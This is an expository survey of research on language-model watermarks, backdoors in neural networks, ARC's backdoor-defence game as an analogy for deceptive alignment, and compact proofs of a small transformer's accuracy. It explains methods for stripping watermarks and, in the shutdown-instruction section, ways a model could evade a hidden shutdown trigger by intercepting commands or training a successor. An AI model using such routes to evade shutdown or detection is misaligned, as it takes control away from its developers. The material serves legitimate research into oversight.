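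Any undetectable scheme can mark an answer only once it contains enough entropy. An answer with ten bits of empirical entropy has a probability of about one in a thousand. A user could ask the same question many thousands of times, measure how often each such answer came up, and compare the frequencies with the original model's. Christ and colleagues prove that anyone can detect a scheme that marks answers with at most t bits of empirical entropy, using a number of queries that grows exponentially in t. The relevant entropy is that of the answer actually given, not the model's average. They describe a model that usually stops at once and occasionally emits a very long random string. Its average entropy can be arbitrarily high, yet nearly all its responses are impossible to mark.

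For a text of L binary tokens, the detector in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* needs empirical entropy of order λ√L. The paper's conference version gives theoretical and experimental support for treating empirical entropy as proportional to length. If it is, a long enough text will always pass. But the threshold in the proof is very cautious. With λ = 128 and a fair coin flip at every step, the average score passes it only after about 34,000 flips. A practical detector would need a lower threshold, which would cause more false alarms.

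### Codes that look random

Changing one word in the label r makes every later number wrong. A second version of the scheme starts a new label whenever enough new entropy has accumulated, so the watermark survives in any long unedited passage. An editor who changes a word in every sentence may leave no such passage.

Error-correcting codes protect messages from errors by adding redundancy. The simplest one repeats each bit three times, so 010 becomes 000111000, and the decoder takes a majority vote in each group. Anyone can see this redundancy, so a model that took its random bits from such a code would behave strangely. Christ and Gunn introduced pseudorandom codes, which hide the redundancy from everyone without the key. A decoder with the key recognises a codeword even after errors, but no efficient observer without it can tell any number of codewords from fresh random strings. The decoder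 must also reject any fixed string, except with negligible probability over the choice of key.

Watermarks that pick each token from a hash of the tokens before it, including Aaronson's, already contain a weak code of this kind, but making them more robust to edits makes repetition start sooner. If each bit depends on the ℓ bits before it, the code tolerates only error rates well below 1/ℓ, and the contexts start to repeat after about 2^(ℓ/2) codewords.

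Christ and Gunn avoid this trade-off with secret parity checks. A check is a small set of positions in which the codeword must contain an even number of 1s. Suppose the codeword is 11011011 and the four secret checks are on positions {1, 4, 6}, {2, 3, 7}, {3, 5, 8} and {2, 6, 8}. Each set contains two 1s, so all four checks pass. If an editor flips the fourth bit, the first check fails and the other three pass. A random string passes each check half the time, so it would pass at least three of the four with probability 5/16, which makes passing three checks weak evidence of a watermark.

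With 1,000 checks the evidence becomes strong. If errors flip each bit independently with probability p, a check on t positions passes with probability

½ + ½(1 − 2p)^t.

For p = 0.2 and t = 3, this is 0.608. About 608 checks pass, compared with 500 for an unmarked string, whose count has a standard deviation of about 16. The gap is nearly seven standard deviations even though a fifth of the bits are wrong.

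To turn the code into a watermark, the sampler uses a fresh codeword as the random seed for each response. Suppose we write the text in bits and the model gives the next bit a probability of 0.3 of being 1. If the seed bit is 0, the sampler emits 0. If the seed bit is 1, it emits 1 with probability 0.6. Seed bits look like fair coin flips, so the output is still 1 with probability 0.3, but it agrees with the seed 80% of the time. The detector can therefore treat the text as a damaged codeword and count the checks that pass, without knowing the prompt or the model's probabilities.

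Predictable text and later editing both act as errors. If the text differs from the seed at 20% of positions and an editor then flips a random 10% of the bits, the combined error rate is 26%. About 555 of the 1,000 checks pass, which is still 3.5 standard deviations above chance.

Christ and Gunn prove that their codes survive any pattern of flipped bits that doesn't depend on the key, up to any fixed fraction below one half. They prove that the watermark survives random substitutions at any constant rate below one half if the text has enough entropy, and random deletions at any constant rate below one if the text has few repeated words. Deletions are harder because they shift everything after them. Christ and Gunn therefore replace each bit of the codeword with a block of random bits whose majority equals it. Random deletions move the block boundaries only a little relative to the length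 of a block, so most majorities survive.

The secrecy of the codewords depends on the difficulty of a problem called Learning Parity with Noise, or LPN. The problem starts with a long list of equations, each stating whether some known subset of a secret string's bits has an even or odd sum. If all the equations are correct, ordinary algebra recovers the secret. If a constant fraction are wrong at random, cryptographers believe that no efficient algorithm can even tell the list from one with random answers. Christ and Gunn need either a strong form of this assumption, in which LPN resists attacks that take time 2^(O(√n)) for codewords of length n, or the ordinary form together with a second assumption, called planted XOR, that nobody can efficiently detect a hidden sparse parity check. An anonymous reviewer pointed out that an earlier version of their paper assumed planted XOR for a range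 of parameters in which it is false, and they were able to keep their theorems after changing the parameters.

Checks on three positions are easy to understand but insecure, because a codeword of 2,000 bits has only about 1.3 billion sets of three positions, and a computer can try them all. Sets of ten positions would give about 3 × 10²⁶ candidates. At an error rate of 26%, however, the signal would be so faint that a gap of 3.5 standard deviations would take about 29 million independent checks, and a codeword needs at least as many bits as independent checks. The theorem describes what happens as n grows, with the size of each check growing like log n. It doesn't guarantee both secrecy and robustness for a text the length of an essay.

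### Better codes since 2024

*Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* (2024) argues that the existence of a robust, undetectable watermark formally implies the existence of a pseudorandom code. It also explains why random errors are too weak a test of such a code. A real editor reads the text before changing it and might submit drafts to a detector, so the code must survive errors that an adversary chooses after seeing codewords and decoding results.

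*Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* (2025) constructs binary codes that survive such adaptive edits, including insertions and deletions. Its security proof covers even attackers with sub-exponential running time, but relies on a new and less tested "permuted codes" assumption. The paper also gives a quasi-polynomial-time attack, taking roughly n^(log n) steps, on the general design of earlier codes. The attack doesn't contradict the proofs that those codes are secure against polynomial-time observers, but it leaves a much smaller security margin than cryptographers usually want.

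Other work increases how much information a watermark can carry. *High-Rate Public-Key Pseudorandom Codes for Edit Errors* (2026) gives codes whose rate, the length of the message divided by the length of the codeword, is close to 1/2 for bits and close to 1 for larger alphabets of fixed size. A high rate helps a provider that wants to embed a model version or a date in the text, but adds little if the provider only wants to know whether the text is marked.

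There is still a gap between what has been proved about watermarks and what has been tested in practice. In *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata*, Wang and Shang (2025) present a practical scheme and test its robustness and speed on LLaMA-3B and Mistral-7B, but they prove undetectability, under cryptographic assumptions, only for a separate theoretical construction.

Christ and Gunn also made progress toward the watermark Aaronson wanted, which anybody can check but only the provider can insert. In one of their schemes, a public algorithm identifies which part of a text came from the model, and no efficient user can forge a text that passes. The scheme also keeps a secret detector, because robustness to edits conflicts with preventing forgery. A robust detector should still recognise a paragraph after someone has inserted the word "not" into it, but a public detector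 that attributed the altered paragraph to the provider would help forgers.

### When no mark can survive

Francati, Pawar and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models* that the limit of one half in Christ and Gunn's theorem applies to any watermark that works through a layer of encoded bits. No such watermark can survive independent changes to more than half of the bits. If an editor replaces every bit with a fresh coin flip, only half the bits change on average, but the result is a random string with no connection to the key. A detector that rarely raises false alarms must treat it as unmarked. For an alphabet of q symbols, random replacement changes a fraction 1 − 1/q of them, so the limit is 75% for four symbols. Francati and colleagues also give constructions that survive every rate of change below the limit. The argument doesn't involve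 computing power, so no hardness assumption could raise the limit.

Francati and colleagues tested a pseudorandom-code watermark for an image generator and found that one routine edit flipped about half of the hidden bits, removing the watermark while leaving the picture looking intact. Flipping half the bits in a text watermark would usually take extensive rewriting.

The number of changed bits is therefore a poor measure of damage. *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) measures quality instead. It calls a watermark strong if no attacker with limited computing power can remove it without significantly lowering the quality of the output. A weak watermark resists only a specified set of changes. The attacker doesn't have to preserve the meaning of the original. If the prompt asked for an essay, the attacker succeeds by producing a different essay that has no watermark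 and would earn the same grade.

Strong watermarks are provably impossible under two assumptions. First, the attacker can compute a quality score for any response to the prompt. Second, the attacker can randomly vary a response in a way that keeps its quality with some minimum probability, and repeated variation can eventually lead from any good response to any other without getting stuck in a fixed cycle.

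The proof applies the coin-flip argument to good responses instead of random strings. It treats the good responses as points in a graph, with two points connected if a single variation leads from one to the other. The attacker starts at the watermarked response and makes random variations, rejecting any that lower the quality. After enough steps, called the mixing time, the attacker's response is almost independent of the starting point. The secret key influenced only the starting point, so the final text is almost independent of the key too. The detector will therefore flag it about as often as it flags any unrelated text, which is at most its false-alarm rate.

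In the simplest version of the theorem, the attacker succeeds with probability about (1 − ε)/2, where ε is the false-alarm rate. For ε = 10%, that is 45%. The factor of one half appears because this version only assumes that the walk mixes when the starting response has at least median quality. A stronger assumption brings the success rate close to 1 − ε. The attacker must try a number of variations proportional to the mixing time divided by the chance that a variation preserves quality, but doesn't need the key or any knowledge of the scheme.

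Zhang and colleagues also ran an experiment with text from Llama-2-7B, a small language model, and three published watermarks. Altering the text lowered the average detection score for the green-list watermark of Kirchenbauer and colleagues from 6.2 standard deviations to 1.6, just below a common detection threshold. GPT-4 rated the altered texts only slightly worse than the originals.

### How far the impossibility theorem reaches

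The theorem doesn't rule out weak watermarks, which can still be useful. Zhang and colleagues suggest using them to keep AI text out of training data and to make cheating or misinformation harder. A person who copies a chatbot's answer and changes a few words is not carrying out a long random walk. Someone who wants to pass off one particular text as their own has a harder task than the theorem's attacker, because the walk may end at a different text. It's also possible to prove security against attackers with restricted access. *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* (2026) does so for image generators when the attacker can consult the detector only in batches.

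The assumptions fail when a prompt has only one good answer, such as the solution to a set of equations in a prescribed format. An attacker then has no other good answer to switch to, but there is also no entropy in which to put a watermark. Zhang and colleagues argue that this is true in general, since both the watermark and the attack need many good responses. That seems right about whether alternatives exist, but it doesn't establish how long the walk between them takes.

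Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025), in *Sandcastles in the Storm*, tested both assumptions on text from Llama-3.1-70B. There are far too many possible essays to compute the mixing time directly, so they started from one of two responses to a prompt, altered it up to a thousand times, and asked a language model which of the two it came from. If the walk had mixed, the model would have been right half the time. It was right in 98.84% of 4,555 tests. They report 100%, but they got that figure by rechecking only the failures with stronger models, which can correct wrong answers but never overturn right ones. The lower figure is fairer, and it is still far above chance.

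The quality judges also made many mistakes. Harel-Canada and colleagues collected 795 human comparisons of original and altered texts, and the best automated judge reached an F1 score of only 77%, a measure that combines missed cases and false positives. On average, the attacks removed the watermark in 26% of cases, but this fell to about 10% after people checked that the text had kept its quality.

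These results are good evidence that the attack was unreliable with the tools tested. They don't refute the theorem, which is conditional, and slow mixing doesn't show that a watermark is safe. A text can keep recognisable traces of its origin, such as its topic and structure, long after its statistical signal has gone. Mixing guarantees removal for every possible scheme, but a particular scheme may fail much earlier. The averages also include weak attacks, and a determined attacker would choose the best one. The judges tested were mostly models from 2024, and Zhang and colleagues expect judging to get easier as models improve, so I expect the 26% to rise.

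Christ and colleagues prove that a user can obtain unmarked text from any undetectable scheme if the model lets users fix the beginning of a response. An undetectable scheme must give the next token its ordinary probability after any beginning, so a text assembled from separate requests for single tokens has the same distribution as unmarked text. This attacker doesn't need to judge quality, but must pay to resubmit all the earlier text with each request for a new token. At GPT-4's prices in 2023, a response of 8,000 tokens would have cost about $960 instead of $0.48. Most of this 2,000-fold increase comes from resubmitting the growing text, so a discount for repeated input would reduce it, but lowering all prices equally wouldn't.

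### Marking the ideas instead of the words

Translation replaces every word of a text but may preserve its ideas. Aaronson asks whether a watermark could exist in the ideas, and how one would define it.

A natural definition of robustness to editing would require the detector to give the same answer for any two texts with the same meaning. The watermark would then have to lie in what the model chooses to say, where it has less freedom than in the wording. Suppose an essay involves ten choices, each among four equally good examples. Those choices have 20 bits of entropy, however many ways there are to phrase the essay. By the argument about low-entropy answers, an observer could notice a watermark in them with roughly a million queries.

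"The same meaning" also needs a mathematical definition. A designer could use a neural network to classify texts as equivalent or not, but the guarantee would then be only as reliable as the network's classifications.

False accusations are also harder to define. Existing definitions protect text written independently of the key. They don't cover a student who reads a watermarked answer, understands it and explains it in her own words, because what she writes depends on the key through the answer she read. If the watermark survives a paraphrase by software, it may well survive hers. Whether flagging her text is a false accusation depends on what the watermark is for, and that has to be decided before anyone can prove a theorem about false accusations.

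The schemes that researchers now call semantic are more modest. Two of the three watermarks in Harel-Canada and colleagues' experiments are of this kind. One of them, SIR, resembles the green list but uses the meaning of the preceding words to decide which tokens to favour, so replacing a word with a synonym should leave later choices mostly unaffected. The signal is still in the tokens, and translation replaces those. Even a true watermark of ideas would be subject to the impossibility theorem, because the random walk can change the ideas too. Francati and colleagues still expect that any large gain in robustness will have to come from the meaning or structure of the content, because pseudorandom codes have already reached their limit.

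### Models that anyone can download

People who download a model can replace its sampler, so the developer must alter the weights to put the watermark in the probabilities that the network computes.

Undetectability does not work as a requirement when a model's weights are public. Its definition lets the observer compare the marked model with the original, and anyone who had both sets of weights could run them on the same prompt and see that the probabilities differed. A more useful requirement is that someone who has only the marked weights cannot remove the watermark without damaging the model. Christ, Gunn, Malkin and colleagues (2024) pursue a provable guarantee of this kind in *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models*. Any such guarantee must assume that the attacker lacks some information, because an attacker who obtained the original weights could simply use those.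 It must also limit how much further training the attacker can do, since enough training could replace the marked model with a new one. Zhang and colleagues' theorem still applies to the model's text, and anyone who has downloaded a capable model can use it as a fairly good judge of quality.

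## What a network's weights can hide, and when a planted trigger can be detected

Anyone who downloads a model can study its weights as well as run it. Aaronson asks what a person can learn from the weights in polynomial time that they could not learn by sending the network inputs and reading its outputs.

Sometimes seeing a network's weights makes a planted trigger much easier to find. Suppose a network has 100 binary inputs and a single neuron that outputs σ(w·x − k + 1), where σ replaces negative numbers with zero. The weights w are +1 at k of the inputs and −1 at the rest. The sum w·x reaches k only if the input has 1s at exactly those k places, so the network outputs 1 on that input and 0 on every other. Someone who could only query the network would need about 2⁹⁹ attempts on average to find this input, but someone with the weights can construct it directly by putting a 1 wherever the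 weight is positive and a 0 everywhere else.

### Questions the weights do not answer efficiently

With one more layer, this advantage can disappear. Deciding whether any input makes a network output 1 is NP-hard, because we can translate 3SAT, which is known to be NP-hard, into this problem. 3SAT is the problem of deciding whether variables can be set to true (1) or false (0) so that every clause in a list is satisfied. One such clause is "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃". For this clause, we build a neuron that computes σ(x₂ − x₁ − x₃). It outputs 1 when x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 0, the only case that violates the clause, and 0 otherwise. We build a similar neuron for each clause, add up their outputs to get V, and add a final neuron that computes σ(1 − V). The network outputs 1 if its input satisfies every clause and 0 if it violates any. An efficient method that worked for all networks would therefore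 also solve 3SAT efficiently.

The question stays hard for very simple networks. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) proves that it is NP-hard for networks with one layer and one output when inputs can be any real numbers. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), which corrected flaws in the original NP-completeness proof, attributes the hardness to the number of neurons that apply σ. Each of these neurons either passes its sum on or outputs zero. Once we fix which neurons output zero, the network is linear and the question is easy. Twenty neurons allow about a million such patterns, and a thousand allow about 10³⁰¹.

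These are worst-case results, but a network can also be hard to inspect because somebody deliberately made it unreadable. An indistinguishability obfuscator is an efficient algorithm that rewrites a circuit (a program made of logic gates) as another circuit with the same outputs. If two circuits of the same size compute the same function, no efficient observer can tell which of them an obfuscated version came from. Neural networks can imitate circuits, because σ(x + y − 1) computes "and" for two bits and 1 − x computes "not", so their weights can be just as unreadable.

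Suppose one model answers each question directly, while another first checks whether it is being tested and then gives the same answer. If the two behave identically on every input, an indistinguishability obfuscator would rewrite them so that no efficient inspection could tell which was which. So if such obfuscators exist, no efficient interpretability method can always recover how a network reaches its outputs. The weights can still be worth inspecting, because cryptographers have proved that for some functions any working code reveals more than queries do. Obfuscation also requires a great deal of computation. Cryptographers showed in 2021 how to build an obfuscator from well-studied hardness assumptions, but *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) describes neural networks that rely on one as far from practical.

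A backdoor is a hidden change to a model that alters its output on rare trigger inputs. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), by Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, argues that undetectable backdoors exist for certain classes of model under cryptographic assumptions. Aaronson reports that Sam Gunn, Miranda Christ and Neekon Vafa have since found technical problems with the paper, and he thinks more work is needed to clarify the situation. One problem is that one of the proposed backdoors gives its owner no real advantage, because people without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the model at least as well. Bogdanov and colleagues credit this observation to Christ and Gunn.

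### A game between an attacker and a defender

Even if nobody can tell in advance whether a model has a backdoor, a defender may be able to check each input for a trigger as it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues study this easier task in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024). They worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and became interested in backdoors because they worried about deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model cooperates when it sees signs that it is in training but not when those signs are missing. Such a model would resemble a backdoored one, with the missing signs as its trigger.

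They define a game for a class F of functions that take n bits and output 0 or 1:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution D over inputs and an original function f from F.
2. Chance draws the trigger x* from D.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must differ from f at x*, but the two may differ with probability at most ε on an input drawn from D.
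4. A fair coin decides whether the defender receives f with a new random input or f* with x*. The defender sees the function's full description, can draw more inputs from D, and must say which case it is.

The class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if the defender has a method that wins against every attacker with probability at least 1 − δ. A defender who guesses wins half the time. A smaller ε helps the defender because it leaves the attacker fewer functions to choose from.

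In a small example, the inputs are the eight three-bit strings, all equally likely. The class has eight functions, each of which outputs 1 on its own special input and 0 on the other seven. Suppose the attacker starts with the function whose special input is 010, and the randomly drawn trigger is 110. The original function outputs 0 on 110, so the backdoored function must output 1 there. The only function in the class that does so is the one whose special input is 110. It differs from the original on two of the eight inputs, 010 and 110, so the attacker may use it if ε is at least 1/4.

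The defender can raise the alarm whenever the function outputs 1 on the given input. An untouched function outputs 1 on a random input one time in eight, so the false-alarm rate is 1/8. The defender misses a backdoor only when the randomly drawn trigger is 010, because the attacker must then change a 1 to a 0. That also happens one time in eight, so the defender wins with probability 7/8. With a thousand inputs and a thousand functions of the same kind, the defender would win 99.9% of the time.

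Suppose the attacker sees the trigger before choosing the original function. If the trigger is 110, the attacker takes the function with special input 110 as the original and a random function, say the one with special input 011, as the backdoored version. The defender receives the function with special input 011 and the input 110, which looks like an untouched function with a random input. One time in eight, the random choice is also 110. The attacker then uses the function with special input 110 as the backdoored version and picks another as the original. The backdoored and untouched cases then have exactly the same distribution, so no detection method can do better than random guessing, even with unlimited computation.

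An attacker who chooses the trigger can also do this. If two functions agree almost everywhere, you can't tell from their descriptions which is the original. The game breaks this symmetry by drawing the trigger at random after the attacker commits to f but before the attacker chooses f*.

### How rare the change has to be

For a defender with unlimited time, the outcome depends on how freely functions in the class can vary. A class shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of labelling those inputs with 0s and 1s, some function in the class produces exactly those labels. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, or VC dimension, is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. The class in the example shatters any single input. It shatters no pair, because none of its functions outputs 1 on two different inputs, so its VC dimension is 1.

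The class of all 256 functions on eight inputs has VC dimension 8. The attacker can pick the original function at random from this class and flip its value at the trigger. The result is also a random function from the class, so the defender can only guess whether the function was altered, even though the change affects just one input in eight.

Christiano and colleagues prove that the best confidence a defender can achieve is

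max(1/2, 1 − Θ(dε)),

where d is the VC dimension and Θ means "up to a constant factor". The defender can win almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1/d, and otherwise cannot.

To win, the defender predicts what the original function would have output on the given input, and raises the alarm if the given function disagrees. To make a prediction, the defender draws m − 1 random inputs, labels them with the given function, and learns from these examples. If all the labels are correct, a classical method by Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth makes a wrong prediction with probability at most d/m. But if the given function has a backdoor, some labels may be wrong, and even one could mislead the learner. The defender therefore keeps m near 1/(5ε), so that a sample contains a changed label with probability at most 1/5. The defender repeats the procedure many times with new samples and takes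 a majority vote. The probability of losing is at most 3d/m, or about 15dε, plus a term that becomes negligible with enough votes. For d = 1,000 and ε equal to one in a million, each sample has about 200,000 examples, and the defender wins at least 98.5% of the time.

A neural network's VC dimension is similar to its number of weights, according to ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*. To guarantee the same 98.5% for a network with a billion weights, the backdoor could affect at most one input in a trillion. Confirming this by random testing would take about three trillion tests without a failure. ARC argues instead that ordinary training would remove any misbehaviour much more frequent than 1/d, if the number of training examples grows in proportion to the number of weights. That makes an ε below 1/d plausible, but the explicit bound is better than guessing only when ε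 is below about 1/(30d). The prediction method also takes exponential time, so the theorem shows that the information needed for defence is available but gives no practical way to extract it.

### Defenders with limited time

A class is efficiently PAC learnable if a polynomial-time algorithm can, with high probability, learn any of its functions to any desired accuracy from random labelled examples. For such a class, the defender can replace the exponential learner with the efficient one and keep the rest of the method the same. So every efficiently learnable class is efficiently defendable if ε is below some inverse polynomial.

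Defence can also be easier than learning. Christiano and colleagues consider a collection of 2ⁿ random functions, which no polynomial-time algorithm can learn. Almost certainly, any two of them differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no permitted f* and the defender wins automatically. The example requires every program to have access to a shared source of random answers, and Christiano and colleagues call it contrived. They have not found a natural class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable, though one candidate is the class of circuits whose depth grows only logarithmically with the number of input bits.

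Decision trees are a natural class for which defence is faster than learning. A decision tree checks one bit of the input, goes left or right depending on its value, and repeats this with other bits until it reaches a leaf marked 0 or 1. If all inputs are equally likely, the defender only needs to follow the input to its leaf and flag the input if the leaf is unusually deep.

To see why, suppose the trigger reaches a leaf at depth a in the original tree and at depth b in the backdoored one. Each path fixes one bit per step, so at least a fraction 2^(−(a+b)) of all inputs follow both paths. The trees disagree on every such input, so this fraction can be at most ε. If ε is 2⁻⁴⁰, about one in a trillion, then a + b must be at least 40, and at least one of the two leaves has depth 20 or more. But in a tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input reaches a leaf that deep with probability at most 1,000/2²⁰,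 or about 0.1%. The trigger was drawn at random, without regard to the backdoored tree, so its leaf in the original tree is almost certainly shallower than 20, and its leaf in the backdoored tree must then be at depth 20 or more. An alarm that goes off whenever an input reaches a leaf at depth 20 or more therefore has a false alarm rate of at most 0.1% and misses at most 0.1% of backdoors.

This defence uses the way the tree computed its answer, without running the tree on any other input. Christiano and colleagues call such defences mechanistic. Here, reading the model's structure clearly works better than sampling its outputs, but the idea is hard to extend. One possible extension, for formulas made of logic gates, is to look for gates that receive an unusual combination of inputs. Thomas Read found a formula that defeats this check. It agrees with "the last two bits are both 1" on every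 input except one, yet on random inputs each of its gates receives every combination at least one time in eight. A defender could expose the unusual part by rewriting the formula, but would need to know which rewriting to use.

If one-way functions and efficient indistinguishability obfuscators exist, there is no efficient defence for the class of all polynomial-size circuits. The attacker can choose an original and a backdoored circuit that differ only at the trigger, and no polynomial-time defender does noticeably better than guessing. Given the same circuit, a defender with unlimited time would win almost every game, because the VC dimension of these circuits grows only polynomially with n while ε is 2⁻ⁿ. A defender who had the secret key used to build the circuits could easily spot the trigger, which is one reason ARC is interested in watching a model's training.

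### Other limits on the attacker

In deceptive alignment, the trigger depends on the model's own reasoning about whether it is in training, rather than being chosen at random, and it may be closely connected to everything else the model has learned. ARC doubts that distilling new models and taking a vote among them would help, since the same kind of training could make the new models deceptive too. Mechanistic defences seem more promising to ARC because they don't rely on learning a new model, but the main example so far is a defence for decision trees. Deliberate obfuscation is unlikely to arise in ordinary training, but ARC is concerned that trained networks may be hard enough to read that they cause the same difficulty in practice.

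*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can influence training only through the labels of examples. If such an attacker succeeds with some number of examples, a defender with the same number of correctly labelled examples can run the same training procedure and obtain a model that recognises the triggers about as well. The attacker therefore cannot install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The attack and the defender's reconstruction both succeeded when the rule depended on one secret position, and both stayed at chance when recovering the rule required solving a hard cryptographic problem.

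The result is consistent with the theorem about circuits because in that theorem the attacker writes the function directly. The result also assumes the defender has labelled examples of triggers, which may be the hardest thing to get. As Kaneko acknowledges, an attacker can make triggers so rare that defenders seldom see one.

A defense can work even when the attacker chooses the trigger, if the correct answers have enough known structure. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a program that adds numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, the user picks a random number u, asks the program for x + u and y − u, and then asks it to add the two results. All three answers are right about 61% of the time, and a majority vote over many values of u makes an error very unlikely. The user never has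 to ask for x + y directly, so a wrong answer planted for that input does little harm.

Goldwasser and colleagues extend the idea to models that predict labels close to a linear or polynomial function, and to some other structured classes. Their attacker can choose any input but cannot control the correct labels, whereas the attacker in ARC's game chooses the original function but not the trigger. Both restrictions break the symmetry between a sound model and a corrupted one. Known structure is a reasonable assumption for arithmetic, but nobody has a comparable description of the correct answers to most questions people ask a chatbot.

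### A hidden shutdown instruction

Aaronson suggests that developers could use a backdoor as a safety device. They would train a model to shut itself off when it receives a secret instruction, such as "ROSEBUD456", and hide this behaviour in the weights so well that the model itself could not find the instruction in any feasible amount of time. When a reader of his blog objected that this was coercion and not alignment, Aaronson compared it to the emergency procedures people want for a nuclear reactor.

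This proposal reverses the roles in the game, making the developer the attacker and the model the defender. Every theorem that helps a defender therefore weakens the guarantee that the shutdown instruction will work. If the model could detect the instruction when it arrived, it could ignore it, even if it could never have found the instruction by searching its own weights.

Aaronson points out that a model may be able to remove or get around a hidden shutdown command without detecting it. The model could put itself inside a program that intercepts anything resembling a shutdown command and replaces it with a different instruction. It could also train a second AI that has the same goals but no hidden command. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, for the structured classes they study, a user can remove a backdoor's effect without learning whether there was one.

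The developer wants a backdoor that the model could remove only by giving up capabilities useful to it. Aaronson poses the formal definition of such a backdoor as an open problem. Watermarking offers a partial precedent, since *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* defines an unremovable watermark for an adversary with limited knowledge of high-quality language. That assumption would be hard to defend here, because the adversary is the model itself, which the developer trained to have that knowledge. A definition would also need to account for the possibility that the model could train a second AI without changing its own weights.

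## Proving a lower bound on a small transformer's accuracy

Understanding how a network works weakens the objection that a proof about it would be hopelessly long. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, with funding from ARC. They trained tiny transformers on an easy task, worked out from the weights how the networks solve it, and used that understanding to prove lower bounds on the networks' accuracy.

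The task, called Max-of-K, is to output the largest of K whole numbers. In the main experiments K is 4 and each number is from 0 to 63, so there are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs, all equally likely. The theorem to prove is that the network answers at least a fraction b of them correctly. This specification is easy to write down, so the only remaining difficulty is the length of the proof.

Each network has 8,320 weights and a single attention head, the component that lets a transformer combine information from different positions. The head gives each of the four numbers a score, exponentiates the scores and rescales them to add up to 1. It then multiplies the vector representing each number by that number's rescaled score and adds the results. The network turns this sum into 64 scores, one for each possible answer, and outputs the highest-scoring answer. Gross and colleagues trained 151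 networks from different random starting points, each on less than 2.5% of the possible inputs. The networks' average accuracy over all inputs was 99.92%.

### The mechanism in the weights

The attention score of a number hardly depends on the other numbers or on its position. The score rises by about 1.24 when the number increases by 1, so each number gets about e^1.24 ≈ 3.5 times as much attention as a number smaller by 1. If the input is 12, 40, 37, 5, then 40 gets about 41 times as much attention as 37, or 98% of the total. The head copies whatever it attends to, so the network outputs 40. Copying is unreliable for numbers up to about 6, but only 7⁴ = 2,401 inputs, or 0.014%, contain no number larger than 6.

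Interpretability researchers usually test such an account by deleting the parts of the model it treats as irrelevant. When Gross and colleagues deleted the part of the attention scores that depends on position, the average accuracy rose slightly, to 99.93%. That is good evidence for the account, but a proof has to allow for the unexplained parts taking whatever values would lower accuracy the most.

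### Brute force and the shorter proofs

Each proof combines a program with a theorem. The program reads a network's weights and outputs a number b. The theorem, which Gross and colleagues prove on paper, is that for any network of this design, b never exceeds the network's true accuracy. They measure the length of the proof by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs, not counting the time people spend studying the network. They don't bound the rounding errors of computer arithmetic and leave that gap for future work.

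The brute-force program finds the exact accuracy by running the network on every possible input. This takes an estimated 2⁴⁷ operations, about 140 trillion. Each number added to the input multiplies the count of possible inputs by 64, so Max-of-20 has about 10³⁶ possible inputs and brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations.

A much shorter proof uses only the fact that the network finds its answer by attending to a single number, and treats everything else as error. For example, take the inputs whose largest number is 40, whose last number is 10, and which have exactly two of the first three numbers below 40. The 40 can go in three places and each of the two smaller numbers can take 40 values, so there are 3 × 40² = 4,800 such inputs. The program checks only the 40 cases in which the two smaller numbers are equal, assuming the least favourable order each time. Gross and colleagues prove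 that if the network is right when both are, for example, 37 and when both are 5, it is also right when one is 37 and the other is 5. If 38 of the 40 checks succeed, the program counts 3 × 38² = 4,332 inputs as correct. It doesn't count the other 468, although the network may well get most of them right.

This program checks 178,816 cases in total. Its running time grows with the cube of the number of possible tokens, so Gross and colleagues call it the cubic proof. It takes about 2²⁵ (34 million) operations and proves an average bound of 95.3%. The comparison with 2⁴⁷ somewhat overstates the benefit of grouping inputs, because much of the reduction comes from computing tables of attention scores once and looking them up. A brute-force program that used the same tables would need roughly 2³³ operations, so grouping inputs reduces the work by a factor of a few hundred. The reduction is much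 larger for longer inputs. On 604 further networks for larger versions of the task, the cubic proof gave average bounds of 94.1% for K = 5, 91.4% for K = 10 and 88.4% for K = 20, each in under two minutes.

The other 100 of the 102 proof strategies are even shorter. Because attention depends almost entirely on a number's size, the program can group all numbers well below the maximum and assume the worst case for them. It does not try to prove the model correct on inputs where the second-largest number is too close to the largest.

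These proofs also rely on combining related quantities before minimising them. Suppose y can be 0 or 100, and we want the smallest possible value of y + (100 − y). The answer is 100, but a program that minimises the two terms separately gets 0 + 0 = 0, because it uses a different y in each. If we know that the second term varies mainly with y, we can move that variation into the first term before minimising. This raises the average bound from 34.9% to 70.2%.

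| Proof | Operations | Average bound |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without the trick | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Sub-cubic, without multiplying out the attention matrices | 2²¹ | 31.6% |

### What a shorter proof costs and what it requires

Random testing gives a higher lower bound on accuracy for less work. If a tester draws 10,000 inputs and finds eight errors, the accuracy is at least 99.85% with 95% confidence. But the cubic proof identifies particular inputs on which the network is certainly right, and the network remains right on them under any other distribution, even if an adversary chooses among them.

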